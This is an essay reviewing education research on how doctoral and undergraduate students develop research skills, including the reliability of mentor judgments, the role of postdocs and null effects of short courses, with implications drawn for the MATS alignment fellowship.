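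Feldon later gave the counts behind the study in a talk, *The Butler Didn't Do It*. The team interviewed 74 pairs of students and mentors. In the autumn, 16 pairs mentioned the same skill and 53 did not. In the spring, only four pairs did. Among the pairs who mentioned the same skill, 44% in the autumn and 75% in the spring disagreed about whether the student was good at it. Four pairs are far too few to show that mentors and students come to disagree more, though the 75% figure gets quoted as a sign that they do. Pairs who mention different skills may not disagree, since a student can worry about her statistics while her mentor admires her experiments.

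The comparison with the rubric is more informative. These are some of the autumn results for mentors.

| What the mentor commented on | Score it was compared with | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Research design | Experimental design | 8 of 15 |
| Literature review | Use of primary literature | 8 of 14 |
| Analysis skills | Data analysis | 5 of 10 |
| Mathematical and statistical skills | Data analysis | 0 of 6 |

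In most categories, neither mentors nor students matched the scores more often than chance. Each row is weak evidence by itself, because with ten cases mentors would have to be right about nine times to do convincingly better than chance, and mentors who were right 70% of the time would do that only about 15% of the time. But across all the autumn comparisons in Feldon's talk, mentors matched the scores 88 times out of 187, or 47%. That total counts many remarks more than once, because the team compared them with several scores. Still, mentors who were right 70% of the time would be expected to match about 131 times.

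Either the mentors misjudged their students or they were judging something else, since a mentor has watched a student work for months while the raters have read one document. eCampus News' *New study reveals STEM mentors are not always as effective* (2014) reports that the researchers partly blamed a lack of time, saying that universities put too much pressure on faculty for them to assess students accurately. *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students’ Research Skills*, a survey of undergraduates, also suggests that time matters. Students rated their own skills higher than their mentors did, and the gaps were largest where the two got on well but spent little time together. At MATS, the mentors tended to give the higher ratings.

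### Eight students over a year

A smaller study shows what a mistaken report sounds like, which averages don't. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship and the Supervision of Science and Engineering Research Assistants* (2013), Maher, Gilmore and colleagues followed eight students through the first year of a doctorate. They scored a research proposal from each student in the autumn and a revised version in the spring, and interviewed the students and their supervisors.

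A biology student, called Alex in the study, described being "berated in front of all the professors and students" for doing one part of his research completely wrong. He called it "probably the best experience" of the year because he could now finish the project. His account is more credible than most, since other people saw what happened. But none of his scores rose between autumn and spring, and several fell slightly.

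Kate, who studied epidemiology, wondered whether she was "just not cut out" for research. She had started at the novice level or below on every skill, and by spring she had reached the intermediate level on nearly all of them.

Supervisors' judgments of their students' progress were of mixed accuracy at best. Lin's supervisor thought her skills had hardly changed, and this mostly matched her scores. Jin's supervisor thought Jin was improving almost daily, but Jin's scores rose for placing his work in context and selecting data and fell for hypotheses and for validity and reliability.

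Alex's scores may not reflect his skill. He was revising an old proposal, so if he was busy in April he may not have changed it much, and what he learned from his public correction may not have been relevant to it. The raters also knew whose proposals they were reading and usually scored both versions. If they expected students to improve, that would have inflated the gains of students like Kate, but it would hardly explain why Alex had none.

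Maher and colleagues found that students whose skills improved most were more likely to describe discussing research in detail with their supervisor, or writing papers together. Li, whose scores rose on nearly every measure, valued a supervisor who gave him time to think instead of only directing him. Few of the eight students got much help from teammates, and Lin blamed a failed experiment on a far too concentrated virus sample from other students.

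In *The Relationship between Undergraduate Research Participation and Subsequent Research Performance*, Gilmore, Vieyra and colleagues (2015) come closer to the question of what people credit for their skills. They interviewed 58 new graduate students about their undergraduate research and scored their proposals. The students stressed how much autonomy they had had and whom they had worked with, but their scores were most strongly associated with how long they had done research. The students may not have been wrong, because nobody asked them which feature had improved their skills most, and people who are good at research may also stick with it longer.

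### Four years in the laboratory

*Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these studies and the most important for the argument about mentors and peers. It covers 336 students who started doctorates in biology at 53 American universities in autumn 2014. Each year the students sent in a piece of research writing, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal, that they had written alone. Two raters who didn't know who had written it scored it on twelve skills, from 0 to 3.25, and their scores agreed closely. The team analysed 297 of the students, leaving out those with too little data.

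The team tracked changes in skill in two ways. First, it sorted students each year into low, medium and high scorers, and counted a "positive transition" when a student moved to a higher group or stayed in the high group. 37% of students did so between the first and second years, 24% between the second and third, and only 7% between the third and fourth. Second, the team fitted curves to all four years of scores and found four patterns: 35% of students improved steadily, 13% got worse and then better, 25% stayed low and 26% declined.

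So about half the students showed no improvement over four years of doctoral training. That is hard to believe if the scores measure skill well. A fourth-year student may know far more than she did in her first year and still score poorly because she sent in a hurried draft. The group seems aware of the problem, since Utah State University lists a 2019 talk by Litson and Feldon on controlling for temporary variation in such scores.

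In their second year, when they had settled in a laboratory, students answered a survey about who took part in ten research activities there, such as "lab discussions to understand contemporary concepts in your field". For each activity, they ticked every group that participated, from the head of the laboratory to undergraduates. One box covered both research scientists and postdocs, who have finished a doctorate but don't yet run a laboratory.

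| Answer in the second year | What it predicted | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs take part in lab discussions | Steady improvement over four years | 4.20 | 1.59 to 11.10 |
| Postdocs take part in lab discussions | Positive transition, third to fourth year | 5.14 | 1.69 to 15.60 |
| Senior students take part in lab discussions | Positive transition, third to fourth year | 4.50 | 1.39 to 14.58 |
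| Senior students use the research literature | Positive transition, second to third year | 3.85 | 1.07 to 13.89 |

Feldon and colleagues summarise this by saying that junior students are over four times as likely to have a positive trajectory when postdocs and senior students actively participate in discussions. But when an outcome is common, an odds ratio of 4 means it is less than four times as likely. If 20% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs don't join the discussions, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that 51% did where postdocs join, or about two and a half times as many. That would still be a very big difference, but at the bottom of the confidence interval the figure would be only 28%.

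The evidence about senior students is weaker. Their participation predicted only single transitions, not steady improvement over the four years, and 7% of 297 students is about 20 people. By the fourth year, 57% of the scores were missing, so the team had to use its model to estimate many students' skill levels. The team tested 78 possible predictors and corrected for the number of tests, which makes it less likely that these results are due to chance.

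### What else could produce the result

Near-peers could well be the cause, since a postdoc is around most days to correct a student. The team interviewed 82 of the students, and about half described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors. Eighteen mentioned hands-on teaching and 17 mentioned feedback. These are self-reports, with the usual problems.

But nobody assigned students to laboratories at random, and good students may end up in laboratories with good discussions. *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2016) compared 36 students who started the year with stronger skills and 39 who started with weaker ones. The stronger students finished the year further ahead than their starting scores would predict, and they said more often that their advisers demanded independence. If students like these look for laboratories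 where people argue about ideas, the postdocs there would seem to be responsible for their faster progress. Some of the widening gap between the two groups may be an artefact of noisy scores, because a student who was strong on most skills was probably better at any one of them than her starting score for it suggested.

The survey answers could mislead too. A keen student who goes to every discussion knows who speaks there, but one who stays away may leave the box for postdocs empty, which the team counted as a no. The supervisor may also be the hidden cause. Students will learn from a postdoc who feels free to say in meetings that an experiment makes no sense, but the postdoc may feel free to say so because of how the supervisor runs those meetings.

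Having postdocs in the laboratory didn't predict students' improvement unless the postdocs took part. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that rich or prestigious laboratories have more postdocs and also turn out better students.

Neither the supervisor's part in laboratory activities nor students' contact with faculty significantly predicted improvement, but this finding needs more scrutiny than it has had. Most supervisors presumably take part in discussions in their own laboratories, and an activity that hardly varies can't predict much. The questions about contact were about the programme's faculty in general, such as whether they were accessible and gave good academic advice. No question covered how often a supervisor criticised a student's ideas or how good the criticism was. Finding a significant result for postdocs but not for supervisors also doesn't establish that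 postdocs matter more.

Feldon's talk describes a more direct test in doctoral students. Advisers' qualities, such as the academic and psychological support they gave, predicted students' satisfaction with them but had little or no association with gains in scores between the first and second years. This is evidence against treating a high rating of a mentor as a sign of learning.

No independent group appears to have replicated the postdoc finding. ECR Hub's *Trajectories into Early Career Research* lists 23 publications from a project that followed biology doctoral students into their careers, including one on mentoring between students and postdocs, but they come from the same research programme as the finding. Researchers can, in principle, account for selection. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) compared medical graduates who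 trained at the US National Institutes of Health with applicants who had passed a first screening but weren't selected. Those who attended were twice as likely to go into research-focused positions. MATS could make a similar comparison with its rejected applicants, though this study measured careers rather than skill.

### Short courses

Alignment programmes are much shorter than doctorates, so the group's study of short courses may seem more relevant. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) used the first two years of data on the biology cohort. Of 294 students, 48 had attended a boot camp of up to two weeks or a summer programme of up to eight. The team compared them with the rest on 115 measures of skill, publications and integration into the academic community, and found no significant difference after correcting for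 the number of comparisons. The few differences that were significant before the correction favoured students who had not attended.

People who take such courses tend to like them. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, for example, 76% of respondents said a feedback-based course had improved their project or research questions a moderate amount or a great deal. Feldon and colleagues suggest that students mistake a course's intensity for its effectiveness, and that the courses may teach skills too early. *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, 2013) had found signs that students learn to place work in context and frame hypotheses before they learn to analyse data and draw conclusions.

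Karen Word, whose organisation teaches short computing courses, reasonably objected in *When Do Workshops Work?* (2017) that the study lumped together courses with different aims. This could hide the benefit of a course that taught writing well. Students who didn't take the courses may also have learned the same material in later classes. With only 48 students compared against 246, the study would miss a true benefit of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, even before correcting for 115 comparisons. Word's evidence that her own workshops succeed is mostly self-reported, but much of it concerns confidence and working habits, which people are better placed to report than their own skill.

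The study is weak evidence about MATS, which is longer than most of these courses and built around a research project.

### How much carries over to alignment

The rubric covers only part of research judgment. Its criteria include a clear hypothesis, suitable controls, honest limitations and labelled axes, but none covers whether the question was worth asking or whether the author should have dropped the project. In early 2024, for example, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind could have written an excellent proposal for improving how well autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity. Raters would have marked the team's discussion of the implications, which can be very good even when the question is poor. Gilmore and colleagues also advise against using the rubric to judge individual researchers, so it would suit comparing cohorts better than assessing job candidates.

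Scores rose slowly, which should worry programmes that rely on self-ratings. The average for the highest-scoring group of biology students rose by about half a point, or 16% of the scale, over the four annual samples. The winter MATS scholars rated their own research taste higher by 15% of the scale after ten weeks. The scales are different, the high-scoring group's membership changed from year to year, and MATS scholars had no classes. Even so, it would be surprising if the scholars improved as much in ten weeks as the students did in three years.

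The feature of laboratories most worth copying is the presence of near-peers such as postdocs, which a cohort of fellows who all start on the same day mostly lacks. In the 2019 study, neither students' social and academic contact with their peers nor junior students' participation in discussions predicted improvement. If the result holds in alignment, it supports including someone a few years ahead of the fellows, perhaps a fellow from an earlier cohort who has stayed on for the extension, but it doesn't support the idea that beginners improve one another's judgment by sharing an office.
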